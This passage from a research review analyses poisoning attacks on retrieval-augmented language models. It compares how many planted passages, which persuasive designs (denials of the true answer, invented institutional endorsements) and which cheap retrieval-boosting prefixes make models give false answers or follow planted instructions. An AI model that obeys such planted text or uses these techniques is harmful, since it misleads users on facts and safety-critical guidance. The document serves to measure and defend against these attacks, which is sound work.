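These rows can't distinguish between the two formulas, but the k = 50 experiment can, because it tests the effect of clean passages, which the formulas differ on. The independence formula has no term for clean passages, so it predicts 98% success on HotpotQA with five poisoned passages, regardless of the number of clean ones. At k = 50, the competition formula predicts 34%, and the measured rate was 41%.

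One could keep the independence assumption by letting p shrink as the context grows (five passages that each succeed 10% of the time would give 41%), but that would mean the clean passages matter. The competition formula doesn't explain how language models read either, since it ignores the order of the passages, among other things, and only one data point supports it. An attack success rate measured when k' equals k is therefore weak evidence about a system that also retrieves honest text.

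### Newer curves

*In RAG We Trust?* (Fasolino, 2026) tests a much smaller system, Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, compressed to run on a computer with 8 GB of memory. As in the second version of Xiang and colleagues' threat model, the attacker rewrites passages after retrieval and before the model reads them. The attacker plants no passages, so the retriever doesn't affect the result. A program made the changes by fixed rules, swapping one name for another, altering a number or inserting a "not". With k = 3, the attacker could alter zero to three passages.

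The paper replaces an earlier version whose code converted the requested level of corruption into a number of passages with a formula that never returned zero. The baseline that Fasolino published as clean therefore contained one altered passage, and the two lowest levels were the same attack. For the new version he ran 1,911 generations with a real control, in which the software confirmed that the "attacked" and "clean" prompts were identical. The two answers matched word for word in 88.4% of these control runs, and the mismatches were not skewed toward either prompt.

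He also found that his rules often had nothing to change. When the software was set to alter three passages, the number rule altered all three in 6% of cases, the name rule in 29% and the "not" rule in 37%. He had earlier ranked the rules by the damage they did, but he withdrew the ranking because the rules had not corrupted equal numbers of passages and the differences between them were within the margin of error. He sorted the results by the number of passages actually altered instead.

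| Passages altered | None | One | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers lost | 0.4% | 35.7% | 54.0% | 72.0% |
| 95% interval for that rate | 0.0–1.3% | 25.0–47.6% | 40.1–66.5% | 51.5–92.0% |
| Answers containing a planted value | 0.0% | 10.8% | 23.5% | 15.2% |
| Answers that decline to commit | 31.3% | 34.8% | 46.0% | 62.9% |
| Number of runs | 418 | 511 | 289 | 105 |

The share of right answers lost, which Fasolino calls the fooled rate, covers only questions that the model answered correctly from clean passages. The independence formula fits again, predicting 59% and 73% from the one-passage rate, but the fit means even less here. The columns compare different questions, because the last one can include only questions whose three passages all contained something to alter. More edits also make it more likely that one of them alters the passage containing the answer, which would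 raise the rate even without any build-up of persuasion.

An answer also counts as lost when the model declines to commit, which it did far more often as the corruption grew. The share of answers containing a planted value peaked at two altered passages and dropped at three. The third alteration therefore seems not to have helped an attacker who wants a particular false answer, though that figure comes from only 105 runs. Fasolino's rules also left some passages with visible contradictions, including one that put the Eiffel Tower in "Madrid, Germany", whereas Zou and colleagues' passages all support one false answer, and this difference probably matters.

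Fasolino's instruction to answer only from the retrieved text may explain part of the curve. Given three true but irrelevant passages, the model declined to answer in all 147 runs. With no passages and permission to use its own knowledge, it got 83.7% right, compared with 77.6% from clean retrieval. The model knew most of the answers but didn't use them because the instruction forbade it. A product that lets the model fall back on what it knows might show a gentler curve, at least for famous facts like these. The test set has only 37 different questions.

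The other 2026 curve comes from Bin Munir, Ononto and colleagues (2026), in *TRIS*. They were studying a defence but also measured the system with it switched off, using OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo on Natural Questions with k = 50. With 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 planted passages, the attack success rates were 0%, 47%, 54%, 64% and 66%, on 100 questions each. With 6, 10, 15 and 20 planted passages, they were 52%, 48%, 52% and 56%, on only 25 questions each.

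Attack success levels off well below 90%. With 25 questions, each is worth four points, so the dip after N = 5 is probably noise. Success shows no sign of rising either, even at N = 20, where planted passages could make up as much as 40% of the fifty retrieved. Poor retrieval is an unlikely reason, since in a separate test in the same paper the retriever included, on average, at least 4.97 of five planted passages among the fifty. GPT-3.5-turbo seems not to have given the target answer on a third to a half of the questions, however often the planted text repeated it.

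The zero at N = 1 is harder to believe. The competition formula, with the weight from Natural Questions above, gives 7% for one poisoned passage among fifty and 13% for two. The independence formula can't produce a jump from 0% with one passage to 47% with two. Perhaps a claim has no effect on the model's answer when it appears once among fifty passages but often changes the answer when it appears twice. That would be an important finding if it held up, but there are reasons for caution. Without a defense, the success rate for five poisoned passages on this question set was 67%, 66% and 55% in different tests within the paper, and the researchers suggest that the lowest figure differs because retrieval ran live. Their clean collection also supplied the right evidence among the fifty passages for only about 68% of questions, so in many cases the poisoned passages may not have had to compete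 with correct evidence. Attacks designed to succeed with one passage are a separate case.

Both of these curves use general knowledge questions. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge Bases* (He, 2026) instead uses official guidance on the UK building regulations, where a wrong answer might give a staircase width too narrow for escape. LightRAG is an open-source system that retrieves passages and also draws on a graph of entities and relations extracted from the documents. He wrote 150 questions with checkable values and registered the hypotheses and thresholds before running any attack.

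Planting five passages per question succeeded on 33 of the 150 targets (22%). Success rose with the number of passages. The system already retrieved the poison every time when there was only one passage, so the extra passages must have helped after retrieval, through repetition or through a larger share of the text. An attack on the graph instead of the passages succeeded on fewer targets (22), the opposite of what He had predicted.

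The 22% success rate is far below the 66% in Bin Munir and colleagues' experiment and the 41% in Zou and colleagues' longest context, although all three results used five passages per question. Several differences could explain the gap, including the model, the subject, the wording of official documents and the scoring. For the 22% figure, an answer counted as a success only if it contained the attacker's value, contained none of the required values and was not a refusal.

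The share of wrong answers also matters less when users can recognise them, but users probably couldn't in He's experiments. Poisoning cut accuracy among answered questions by 21.6 points but made strongly assertive answers only 4.3 points less common.

### Severity is a different scale

Counting poisoned passages doesn't capture differences in how the text is corrupted. In *RAGSTRESS*, Yang, Ma and Du (2026) varied the kind and severity of corruption instead. They converted multiple-choice exam questions on 57 subjects into short reference articles and had a language model write corrupted versions of each. The four types of corruption include asserting a wrong answer, damaging only the numbers while keeping the correct answer label, and replacing the content with related but useless filler. Each type has a subtle, a moderate and an obvious form. With k at 5, five models each answered 700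 questions under 15 conditions, giving 52,500 answers.

In each corrupted condition, a filter limits the retriever to documents of one type and one severity. The model never sees the clean article for the question, so these tests resemble the high end of the count curves, where the attacker controls every passage. Llama 3.1 8B answered 42.3% of the questions correctly with no retrieval, 98.6% with clean retrieval and 27% when the articles contained plausible false answers. Guessing among the four options would give 25%.

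Across the five models, corruption that asserts something false did much more harm than corruption that merely withholds information. Five retrieved passages full of filler should therefore do much less harm than five that agree on a false answer, though k' would be the same for both. The three severity levels describe how conspicuous the error is, not how much corruption there is. The language model that wrote the corrupted text assigned these levels, and no human readers checked them.

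Yang and colleagues included one mixed condition, with no filter, in which about 79% of the retrieved text came from corrupted documents. They warn against treating accuracy on such a mixture as the worst case. The mixture overstates the threat because so much of the text is corrupted, but understates it because some of the corruption is mild. They also measure lost accuracy, which is broader than an attacker's success in getting one particular answer.

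### Mentioning the target answer and endorsing it

Zou and colleagues count an attack as successful if the model's answer contains the target string. If the target is "Tim Cook", they would count the answer "one of the passages names Tim Cook, but the others name Sam Altman" as a success.

Dahal and Xiong (2026), in *Prevented is Not Protected*, measured how often an answer contains the attacker's target string without endorsing it. They ran Zou and colleagues' attack on 100 HotpotQA questions with Llama 3 8B, k = 5 and one planted passage. Without any defence, 60 answers contained the target string. A second language model read each answer and judged that 35 endorsed the target, with nine more uncertain. The attack therefore succeeded on 60% of questions under the usual string-matching rule, but on between 35% and 44% if success requires endorsement.

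On Natural Questions, the judge counted 42 endorsements, and the string count without defences was 64, calculated from the reductions the paper reports for the defended systems.

Some of the 60 matches on HotpotQA were probably not caused by the attack. One defence tested was an instruction to be careful about unreliable evidence, and it lowered the number of matches on clean passages by 13. At least 13 of the 100 undefended answers must therefore have contained the target string without any poisoning. Many HotpotQA questions ask which of two named people or things fits a description, and a full answer may well name both.

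The judge is a language model and could be wrong, but the researchers' own reading of the answers supports its result. They checked the 40 answers whose label changed when they switched on one defence. In 20 of these, the target string appeared only with the defence on, which would normally count as an error caused by the defence. In 14 of those 20, the answer mentioned the target while questioning or rejecting the poisoned evidence.

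Zou and colleagues also checked their scoring by hand and concluded that it was reliable. For five models on Natural Questions, the human count differed from the string-matching count by at most five points when the attacker had no access to the retriever, and by at most eight when the attacker did. In one of their examples, the program recorded a success for an answer saying that John Williams wrote the music for *The Phantom of the Opera* in an alternate universe and Andrew Lloyd Webber wrote it in ours.

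The two findings are compatible. The human check used five planted passages, which made up almost the whole context, so there was little conflicting evidence. Dahal and Xiong found their large gap with one planted passage, when up to four other passages could support the right answer. A model given conflicting passages is more likely to describe the conflict, and that description contains the target string.

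If that is right, a stricter rule would lower the left end of Zou and colleagues' curve and barely change the right end. The size of the correction is a guess, because the two papers used different models. Scaling by the ratios that Dahal and Xiong found (35 out of 60, and 42 out of 64) would lower the one-passage rates on HotpotQA and Natural Questions from 54% and 48% to about 32% each. From 32%, the independence formula predicts 85% for five passages, but Zou and colleagues' manual count for PaLM 2 on Natural Questions was 98%. Lenient scoring may therefore partly explain the close fit in the previous calculation, and the true curve may start lower and climb more steeply.

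| Experiment | Model | What counts as success | Likely effect of requiring endorsement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zou and colleagues, one to five of five | PaLM 2 | Answer contains the target string | Large fall at one or two passages, little at five |
| Bin Munir and colleagues | GPT-3.5-turbo | Answer contains the target string | A fall of unknown size, since most retrieved passages are clean |
| Fasolino | Llama 3.1 8B, compressed | A right answer becomes wrong or withheld | A steep fall, as planted values appear in only 11%, 24% and 15% of answers |
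| He | One model in LightRAG | Attacker's value, no correct value, no refusal | Little change |
| Dahal and Xiong, one passage | Llama 3 8B | Both rules, side by side | 60% to 35% on HotpotQA |

Fasolino's planted-value rate overstates how often answers endorsed a planted value, because 57.6% of the answers that repeated one also declined to commit.

PaLM 2 and GPT-3.5-turbo are several generations old, and the Llama models in the table are small ones from 2024, so their curves may not hold for the large models that companies deploy now. Yang and colleagues tested a 2026 model, Claude Opus 4.6, but they varied the type and severity of the corruption, not the number of corrupted passages.

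The direction of the error is also unclear. A stronger model may be better at detecting that one passage contradicts four others, but it may also more faithfully follow an instruction to rely on the retrieved text. In Fasolino's experiment, following that instruction kept the model from giving answers it could otherwise have given. Yang and colleagues found that a model's accuracy without retrieval does not predict how robust it is to corrupt retrieved documents.

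## Can a single planted passage be enough?

Many attackers can't plant five passages for one question. *DenialRAG* (Zhurekbay, Liu and Li, 2026) describes an attacker who can edit one public paragraph, get one page indexed or change one entry in a company's knowledge base, but can't coordinate several documents. In that case N is 1, and if the retriever returns five passages, the planted one competes with four that other people wrote.

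Planting one passage takes less access than planting several, and *Architecture Matters* (Korn, 2026) gives another reason to study this case, which is that planting many documents raises the risk of detection. Whether it does depends on the detector. Dahal and Xiong tested detectors that reject a set of retrieved passages when their similarity scores are unusually uneven, with a threshold that rejects about 1% of clean sets. On HotpotQA, one of these detectors caught 59 of the 60 successful attacks that used a single planted passage, but none of the 96 that used five. This is presumably because a lone passage written to match the question scores well above its neighbours, while five of them fill the context and score alike. On Natural Questions, the same detector caught only half of the successful single-passage attacks (32 of 64).

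### Why the clean passages should win

*One Shot Dominance* (2025), which introduces the AuthChain attack, gives two reasons to expect a single false passage to fail. Models tend to prefer answers that several retrieved passages repeat, and answers that agree with what they learned in training.

The researchers tested this on 118 HotpotQA questions that GPT-3.5 could answer without retrieval. They changed the correct answer in authentic documents to a wrong one, then mixed the altered documents with correct ones in different proportions. The table gives the share of questions on which the model adopted the wrong answer.

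| Share of correct documents | Half | Two thirds | Three quarters |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, altered documents | 37.6% | 14.5% | 7.6% |
| GPT-4, altered documents | 41.1% | 16.2% | 16.8% |
| GPT-4o, altered documents | 17.9% | 7.6% | 2.5% |
| GPT-4o, altered documents with invented endorsements | 55.5% | 43.5% | 46.1% |

A document that merely states a falsehood does lose to true ones. Under the competition formula, GPT-4o's 17.9% at an even split implies that such a document had about a fifth of the weight of a true one. The formula then predicts 10% and 7% for the other two columns, slightly above the measured rates.

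In the last row, the researchers added made-up endorsements from respected institutions, and the attack still succeeded 46% of the time against three correct documents for every false one. The formula predicts 29%, so the number of opposing documents matters much less here.

### Attacks designed for one passage

Besides AuthChain and DenialRAG, at least three published attacks assume a single planted passage (N = 1): CorruptRAG (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), *ToxicRAG* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) and *Logic Hijacking of RAG* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). AuthChain tries to make the false answer look better supported than the true one. In the other four attacks, the planted passage addresses the competing answer as well as asserting its own. When Zhurekbay and colleagues removed the denial from their passages, average success across four models fell by 17 points.

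The table compares the test settings. Every attacker knows the question and chooses the false answer. The last column gives the success rate of PoisonedRAG, Zou and colleagues' attack, when the same researchers limited it to one passage.

| Attack | What else the attacker needs | k | Clean collection | Models | Success | PoisonedRAG, one passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CorruptRAG, as Korn tested it | The correct answer | 10 | 2.7 million passages | GPT-5-mini | 83% (judge) | Not tested |
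| AuthChain | Nothing | 5 | Original collections of three question sets | Six, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 | 74–90% (string) | 25–69% |
| DenialRAG | The correct answer | 5 | Three question sets | Eight, from Mistral 7B to GPT-5.5 | 31–94% (string) | 25–73% |
| ToxicRAG | Nothing (a language model supplies the correct answer) | 5 | 115 to 9,139 passages | Four with 4 to 8 billion parameters | 61–91% (judge) | 22–46% |
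| Logic hijacking | Six questions to the target system | 5 | 2.7 to 8.8 million passages | Four with 8 to 70 billion parameters | 24–82% (judge) | 10–47% |

"String" means that the answer only had to contain the attacker's target. "Judge" means that a language model decided whether the answer adopted it.

PoisonedRAG is much less successful with one planted passage than with five. With five, Zou and colleagues reported success rates of 88% or more on every model they tested. When Dahal and Xiong cut the attack from five passages to one on Llama 3 8B, string-match success fell from 96 to 60 questions out of 100 on HotpotQA and from 92 to 64 on Natural Questions. When their judge required the model to endorse the attacker's answer, success fell from 77 to 35 on HotpotQA and from 59 to 42 on Natural Questions, with another 9 to 25 answers uncertain in each test. Requiring endorsement also lowered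 the five-passage rates, by more than Zou and colleagues' hand check had suggested.

The success column doesn't give a fair ranking of the attacks, because the papers use different models, collections and scoring rules. Three of the papers have setups similar enough to compare, since each tests one planted passage on Natural Questions with Llama 3.1 8B and k = 5.

| Attack | Zhurekbay and colleagues | Zhao and colleagues | Lu and colleagues |
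|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG | 56% | 34% | 30% |
| CorruptRAG | 66% | 65% | 77% |
| AuthChain | 83% | 58% | 80% |
| The paper's own attack | 88% | 82% | 88% |

In each paper, the new attack outperforms the others. That may be real progress, but researchers have less reason to tune a rival's attack than their own, and AuthChain's results vary by 25 points depending on who ran it. The higher PoisonedRAG figure in the first column comes from string matching, and the two lower ones come from judges. This fits Dahal and Xiong's finding that models often mention a lone passage's answer without endorsing it.

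Korn's test is the most convincing evidence that one passage can be enough, partly because Korn was not introducing an attack. Before the attack, the retriever returned ten passages for each of the 921 questions, including correct evidence, so the planted passage usually had to compete with that evidence. An attack counted as a success only if the response gave the false answer and not the correct one. CorruptRAG succeeded 83.0% of the time against GPT-5-mini. Zhurekbay and colleagues also got 83% with the same model and question set, though they retrieved five passages and scored responses by string matching. Both figures are lower than the 95% that Korn says the original CorruptRAG paper reported for this variant.

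Korn also planted an ordinary false passage that was not written to be easy to retrieve. It succeeded on 32.8% of questions, partly because the retriever returned it only about 61.5% of the time. Among questions that the system answered correctly without an attack and for which it retrieved the planted passage, the ordinary passage succeeded on 49.3% and CorruptRAG on 81.9%. Most of CorruptRAG's advantage therefore comes from how its text affects the model after retrieval. Korn treats the ordinary passage as a stand-in for honest mistakes in a knowledge base, and about half of these misled the system once retrieved.

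### The model matters as much as the attack

Zhurekbay and colleagues tested the widest range of models, and no attack was best on all of them. DenialRAG averaged 83.5% on four cheaper models and 53.2% on four stronger ones, while CorruptRAG fell only from 76.5% to 64.7%. The researchers suggest that a strong model can check a direct denial against what it learned in training, but is less able to reject a claim that the facts have changed since then.

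Newer models weren't consistently safer. DenialRAG's average success rate was 52% on GPT-4o, 69% on GPT-5.2 and 40% on GPT-5.5. CorruptRAG's ranged from 69% to 91% on GPT-5.5, depending on the question set. Planted instructions, included for comparison, succeeded on 91 to 99% of questions with GPT-5.2 but only 34 to 43% with DeepSeek-V4-flash. An attacker who can plant only one passage and doesn't know which model will read it would have to guess which kind to write.

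Querying the target system beforehand may not help an attacker much. Zhao and colleagues let the attacker ask the system six questions before writing the passage. On Natural Questions, the attack success rate was 82% with this step and 73% without it. The difference was smaller on HotpotQA and absent on MS MARCO, and it was not statistically significant on any of the three datasets.

The user's behavior can matter more. The attacks all assume a known question, but *One Shot Dominance* found that rewording it never lowered AuthChain's success rate by more than six points. Discussing the same subject before asking the question had a much larger effect. With GPT-3.5, three rounds of earlier conversation cut AuthChain's success rate from 90% to 61% on HotpotQA and from 74% to 57% on Natural Questions. PoisonedRAG's fell from 69% to 27% on HotpotQA and from 54% to 24% on Natural Questions. The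 researchers suspect that the earlier turns supply evidence for the correct answer. Tests that ask each question without prior conversation may therefore overstate the risk to a chat assistant.

### Adding clean passages around the planted one

If clean passages can outweigh a planted one, adding more of them should weaken the attack. Zhurekbay and colleagues tested this for DenialRAG on Natural Questions by always including the planted passage and filling the remaining places with clean ones.

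| Passages in the context (k) | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 87% | 86% |
| 3 | 87% | 90% |
| 5 | 89% | 88% |
| 10 | 93% | 86% |
| 20 | 93% | 83% |

Adding nineteen clean passages made almost no difference to the attack's success rate. The competition formula, fitted to the results at k = 5, predicts a fall to about 63% for Mistral and 61% for Llama at k = 20. It also predicts 100% at k = 1, where the planted passage is the only one, but 13 or 14% of those attacks failed. The same resistant questions could account for most of the failures in the other rows. At k = 5, the planted passage's position also made little difference.

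There are reasons to be careful with this result. Lower-ranked clean passages are less likely to answer the question, so some of the added passages may have been irrelevant, and irrelevant text competes less with the planted passage than the correct documents in the *One Shot Dominance* test did. The result comes from two small models and one question set. Success meant only that the target string appeared, and a passage that names both the correct answer and the target might well lead a model to repeat both. The researchers always included the planted passage, so they didn't test whether it would be retrieved.

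CorruptRAG succeeded much less often when its single planted passage was one among thousands. One of Korn's systems read whole articles, typically about 2,600 passages, and wrote code to search and compare them. The attack still succeeded on 24.4% of the questions that this system could otherwise answer, compared with 81.9% for the ordinary system with ten passages. Korn can't say how much of the protection came from the extra text and how much from the way the system processed it.

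### Does the planted passage have to rank first?

Lu and colleagues compared attacks and found that those whose passages ranked higher did not always succeed more often. On Natural Questions, PoisonedRAG got a planted passage ranked first for 90% of questions and ToxicRAG for 47%, yet PoisonedRAG succeeded on 30 to 46% of questions and ToxicRAG on 86 to 91%. Evidently, a passage doesn't need to rank first if its content is persuasive enough.

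Lu and colleagues warn that each of these figures comes from one run of 100 questions, with no uncertainty intervals. The variation between runs may be large. ToxicRAG scores 88% on Natural Questions with Llama 3 8B in their main table, but 71% in a later table under what appear to be the same settings. That 17-point gap is larger than any of ToxicRAG's leads over the next best attack, which range from 0 to 11 points.

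The later table also weakens the claim about rank. It shows ToxicRAG with four retrievers. On Natural Questions, the more often a retriever ranked a planted passage first, the more often the attack succeeded, with success rates rising from 68% to 79%. The other two question sets show roughly the same pattern. Rank may therefore matter for a given attack, even though it doesn't explain why one attack beats another.

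The rank figures are also hard to interpret because they count planted passages written for other questions too. On Natural Questions, the collection held only 115 to 127 clean passages alongside 100 planted ones, and on average more than two of the five retrieved passages were planted. The model therefore received one planted passage about its question, as intended, but often with fewer than four clean ones.

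### Removing passages one at a time

An attack with five planted passages might need all five, or one of them might be enough. Dahal and Xiong tested this by rerunning the same questions with passages removed, using PoisonedRAG passages, Llama 3 8B and k = 5. They first removed every planted passage without replacing it, then kept one planted passage at a time.

With five planted passages on Natural Questions, 92 of 100 answers contained the target. In 90 of those 92 cases, the answer from clean passages had not contained it, and in 87 of the 90, removing the planted passages made the target disappear. In 91 of the 92 successful cases, at least one planted passage produced the target without the other four. On HotpotQA this was true of all 96 successful cases, and of all 95 when Dahal and Xiong switched to a model with 70 billion parameters.

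These numbers are weaker evidence about an attacker with one planted passage than they seem. On HotpotQA, the five planted passages had filled the context, so the one that remained had no clean passage to compete with. Zou and colleagues also designed each passage to work alone, so the removal test largely confirms their design. The tests with one planted passage and up to four clean ones are closer to a real attack, and the target appeared much less often in them.

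Dahal and Xiong also ran a split-knowledge test, in which the planted passage was supposed to be insufficient on its own. It supplies one part of a false conclusion, and a legitimate passage supplies the other. They ran 311 HotpotQA cases and repeated each with the planted passage removed, the legitimate one removed, and both removed.

The target appeared in 27 of the 311 cases. The planted passage was supposed to be incomplete, but it could produce the target alone in 17 of the 27. Only 7 cases needed both the planted and the legitimate evidence. One reason for the low count is that the retriever returned both passages in just 149 cases, but 7 out of 149 is still under 5%. A different retriever gave 2 such cases, and the 70-billion-parameter model gave none. Some of the 27 may not be successes, since 10 of the 311 answers contained the target string before the attack. With these models,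 an attacker gains little by relying on legitimate text to supply what the planted passage leaves out.

### One passage among fifty

Bin Munir and colleagues' result is hard to reconcile with these findings. In their sweep, one planted passage among fifty did not produce the target answer on any of 100 questions. Yet a single passage can mislead their model, GPT-3.5-turbo. In *One Shot Dominance*, one PoisonedRAG passage at k = 5 misled GPT-3.5 on 54% of questions from Natural Questions.

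The most obvious difference is that the planted passage competed with 49 other passages instead of four. The competition formula predicts a success rate of about 9% for one passage among fifty when fitted to the 54% result, and about 1% when fitted to GPT-3.5's result with plain altered documents (37.6% at an even split). Zero successes in 100 questions would be unlikely at 9% but unsurprising at 1%. The extra passages could therefore explain the zero, but not the jump to 47% with two planted passages.

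The passages also differ in content. Their attack wasn't designed to work with a single passage, while DenialRAG lost little or no effectiveness as k rose to 20. If that held at k = 50, a passage that addresses the competing answer would succeed where a bare assertion fails. The models and instructions differ too.

None of these papers reports a test that placed a bare assertion and a denial in the same fifty-passage context with the same model, which would separate these explanations. Lu and colleagues came closest when they raised k to 100 for ToxicRAG, AuthChain and CorruptRAG. Success changed differently for each attack, but each result again came from a single run, the longest contexts may have been cut off, and the comparison left out PoisonedRAG.

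## How much planted text reaches the model?

Most of the experiments above either put the poisoned passages straight into the context or used a retriever that returned nearly all of them. Outside the laboratory, attackers can add text to a collection, a mailbox or a web page, but it reaches the model only if the search software retrieves it.

### From planting to success

Suppose an attacker plants N passages for one question and the retriever returns k' of them. The overall ASR is an average over every possible k', weighted by how often each one occurs:

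$$\mathrm{ASR} = \sum_{j=0}^{\min(N,k)} \Pr(k' = j) \times \Pr(\text{success} \mid k' = j).$$

With a single planted passage, the overall attack success rate (ASR) is the chance that the model reads the passage times the ASR when it does. With more passages, the second factor depends on how many of them the model reads. For example, Zou and colleagues measured an ASR on Natural Questions of 48% with one poisoned passage among five and 76% with two.

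The table shows an attacker who plants two passages, assuming that the retriever returns each one independently of the other.

| Chance that the retriever returns each passage | Neither arrives | One arrives | Both arrive | Overall ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1% | 18% | 81% | 0.18 × 48% + 0.81 × 76% ≈ 70% |
| 0.5 | 25% | 50% | 25% | 0.50 × 48% + 0.25 × 76% = 43% |

The passages are equally persuasive in both rows, so weaker retrieval alone lowers the attack's success rate by 27 points. Planting more passages can make up for this. Based on the rest of the same curve, five passages that each have a 0.5 chance of being retrieved would succeed about 75% of the time.

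Independence is a doubtful assumption, though. Passages written for the same question tend to resemble each other, so a retriever that ranks one of them highly will probably rank the others highly too. If both passages arrive half of the time and neither arrives otherwise, the ASR is 38% instead of 43%. If exactly one always arrives, it is 48%. The average k' is one in all three cases, but the attacker does worse when the passages arrive together because the second adds less than the first. Precision and recall are averages, so they don't determine the ASR by themselves.

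The calculation also takes its success rates from an experiment in which the researchers set k' themselves. In ordinary use, planted text probably reaches the model most easily when the collection has little else on the subject, and therefore less to contradict it. These rates would understate the attacker's chances on questions about such subjects.

### One passage for many questions

The attacks so far assume that the attacker knows the question. In *Poisoning Retrieval Corpora by Injecting Adversarial Passages*, Zhong, Huang and colleagues (2023) dropped that assumption and tried to write passages that a retriever would return for almost any question, which they called corpus poisoning. They tuned the passages on one set of questions, added them to the 2.6 million passages of the Natural Questions collection, and counted the new questions for which at least one planted passage ranked in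 the top twenty.

| Retriever | 1 planted passage | 10 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 84% | 98% | 99% |
| Contriever, trained further on MS MARCO | 0.5% | 53% | 81% |
| ANCE | 1% | 15% | 34% |
| DPR, trained on several question sets | 0% | 11% | 28% |
| DPR, trained on Natural Questions | 0% | 4% | 19% |

With 500 planted passages, less than 0.02% of the collection, every retriever in the table returned at least one of them for half or more of the questions. Keyword search with BM25, a standard formula that scores a document by the words it shares with the question, returned none of the 50 passages aimed at it.

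This attacker needs the retriever's parameters, and passages tuned for one retriever were almost useless against another. The passages are also mostly incoherent text. When Zhong and colleagues required each passage to begin with a fixed conspiracy claim, the share of questions for which Contriever retrieved a planted passage fell from 84% to 12% with one planted passage and from 98% to 60% with ten. Zou and colleagues compared this kind of attack with their own and found it ineffective at making a model give a chosen answer. In terms of the sum above, its rate of delivery is high but its rate of success given delivery is low.

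A general-purpose planted passage reaches the model more often when everyone asks about the same few things. Solanki, Praharaj and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Base Poisoning Attacks and Defense for Policy-Aware LLM-RAG Framework*, studied a system that directs military drones and ground robots. Its collection holds 60 rules, and for each operator's order the retriever gives the model three of them (k = 3), so at most three planted rules can reach the model at a time. One planted rule, 1.6% of the enlarged collection, reached the context for 17 of 20 test orders (85%). With five planted rules, an average of 2.65 of the three retrieved rules were the attacker's, and planting up to twenty did not raise that average.

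The test used only 20 orders, so the result is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 62% to 97%. The attacker also knew the embedding model and the operators' usual vocabulary. Solanki and colleagues counted a mission as failed whenever a planted rule was in the context, whatever the model then decided. Their 85% is therefore a delivery rate, not a rate of corrupted mission decisions as they describe it, and it belongs in the first factor of the sum.

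### A passage for one known question

Attackers who know the question can get planted text retrieved much more easily. Zou and colleagues' attackers filled nearly all the places without any access to the retriever. In *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning*, Sung, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested retrieval alone, with no model answering questions. They used two small public collections, SciFact (5,183 documents) and NFCorpus (3,633), and planted documents that contained the target question followed by a standard injection text. Five such documents make up 0.10% of SciFact and 0.14% of NFCorpus. The table gives the share of questions with at least one planted document in the top ten, and the average number of them there.

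| Search method | SciFact | NFCorpus |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 (keywords) | 100%, 5.0 documents | 88%, 4.3 documents |
| Latent semantic analysis (an older kind of embedding) | 100%, 5.0 documents | 82%, 3.6 documents |
| Hybrid of the two | 100%, 5.0 documents | 91%, 4.2 documents |

BM25 did not return Zhong and colleagues' general passages, but it returns nearly everything that repeats the question. BGE-small, a modern embedding model, returned at least one planted document for 100% of SciFact questions and 99% of NFCorpus questions.

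On NFCorpus, the five planted documents tended to arrive together or not at all. The hybrid search returned 4.2 of them on average, or 84%. If each had arrived independently with that probability, about one question in ten thousand would have received none. In fact, 9% received none, and the rest received 4.6 on average. Planting one document reached 89% of the questions and planting five reached 91%, so the extra documents mostly added planted text for questions the first had already reached. The five documents differed only in the text after the question, and an attacker who varied the wording more might make them less likely to all fail together.

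The planted documents didn't usually displace all the genuine, relevant ones. With five planted for a SciFact question, the hybrid search's ten passages still included at least one relevant document for 55% of questions, down from 66% without the attack. For that 55%, a model could have compared the planted text with a relevant document.

The attacker did not need to know the exact question. For 162 SciFact questions with at least eight significant words, Sung and colleagues planted documents containing two of each question's significant words, chosen at random. The hybrid search returned at least one planted document for 39.5% of the questions, and for 89.5% when the documents contained four of the words. An attacker who can guess a question's subject may be able to guess four of its words, though real users don't always write questions with eight significant words.

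### Retrieval for 21 cents

Planted instructions are less likely to be retrieved than planted answers, because an instruction to send an email or run a program is unrelated to what the user asked. The best evidence comes from *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (USENIX Security 2026), by Chang, Bao and colleagues. (This is not the Chang whose group devised the nine labels for injections.) The researchers drew 100 questions from each of eleven public collections, which ranged from 26,000 to 8.8 million documents, and planted one malicious text per question. No plain injection reached the top five results in any collection.

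The attacker then puts a short string in front of the injection, computed only to raise the planted text's similarity to the question. The attacker must know the question and be able to query the embedding model, but needs no access to its parameters and never sees the collection. Computing one string takes up to 150,000 queries, which cost $0.21 with OpenAI's or Voyage's cheaper embedding models and $0.76 with Alibaba's. In seven collections, a string of five to ten tokens brought the planted text into the top five almost every time. On MS MARCO and ArguAna (a collection of arguments), it took around fifteen tokens to do so more than 80% of the time.

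Chang and colleagues report near-100% retrieval across 11 benchmarks and 8 embedding models. They tested one embedding model on all 11 benchmarks, and compared all 8 models on only one, FiQA, a collection of financial questions. Seven of the models returned the planted text every time, and the eighth, from OpenAI, did so 90% of the time. Every figure in a companion table on FiQA is a multiple of ten, which suggests that these comparisons used far fewer than 100 questions.

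A string computed for one embedding model often failed on another. On OpenAI's model, strings built with the other seven models got the planted text retrieved at most 30% of the time, while strings built with OpenAI's model got it retrieved 74% of the time on average across all eight models. Chang and colleagues suspect that attackers need to know or guess which kind of embedding model the target uses.

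The attack's success depended on how closely the clean documents matched the question, and the size of the collection made no visible difference. Chang and colleagues measured this competition by the similarity score of the fifth-ranked clean document, which the planted text must beat. On NFCorpus this score averaged 0.64 and the attack never failed. On MS MARCO it averaged 0.75 for questions where the attack succeeded and as much as 0.82 where it failed. A company's collection is therefore harder to poison on a subject if it has many good documents on that subject, however many other files it contains.

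### Delivered text that still fails

Chang and colleagues also ran complete attacks on an email assistant, using a real employee's mailbox from the Enron collection and ten ordinary questions about its contents. These runs allow a test of the decomposition because the paper reports delivery, success when the injection is always in the context, and overall success.

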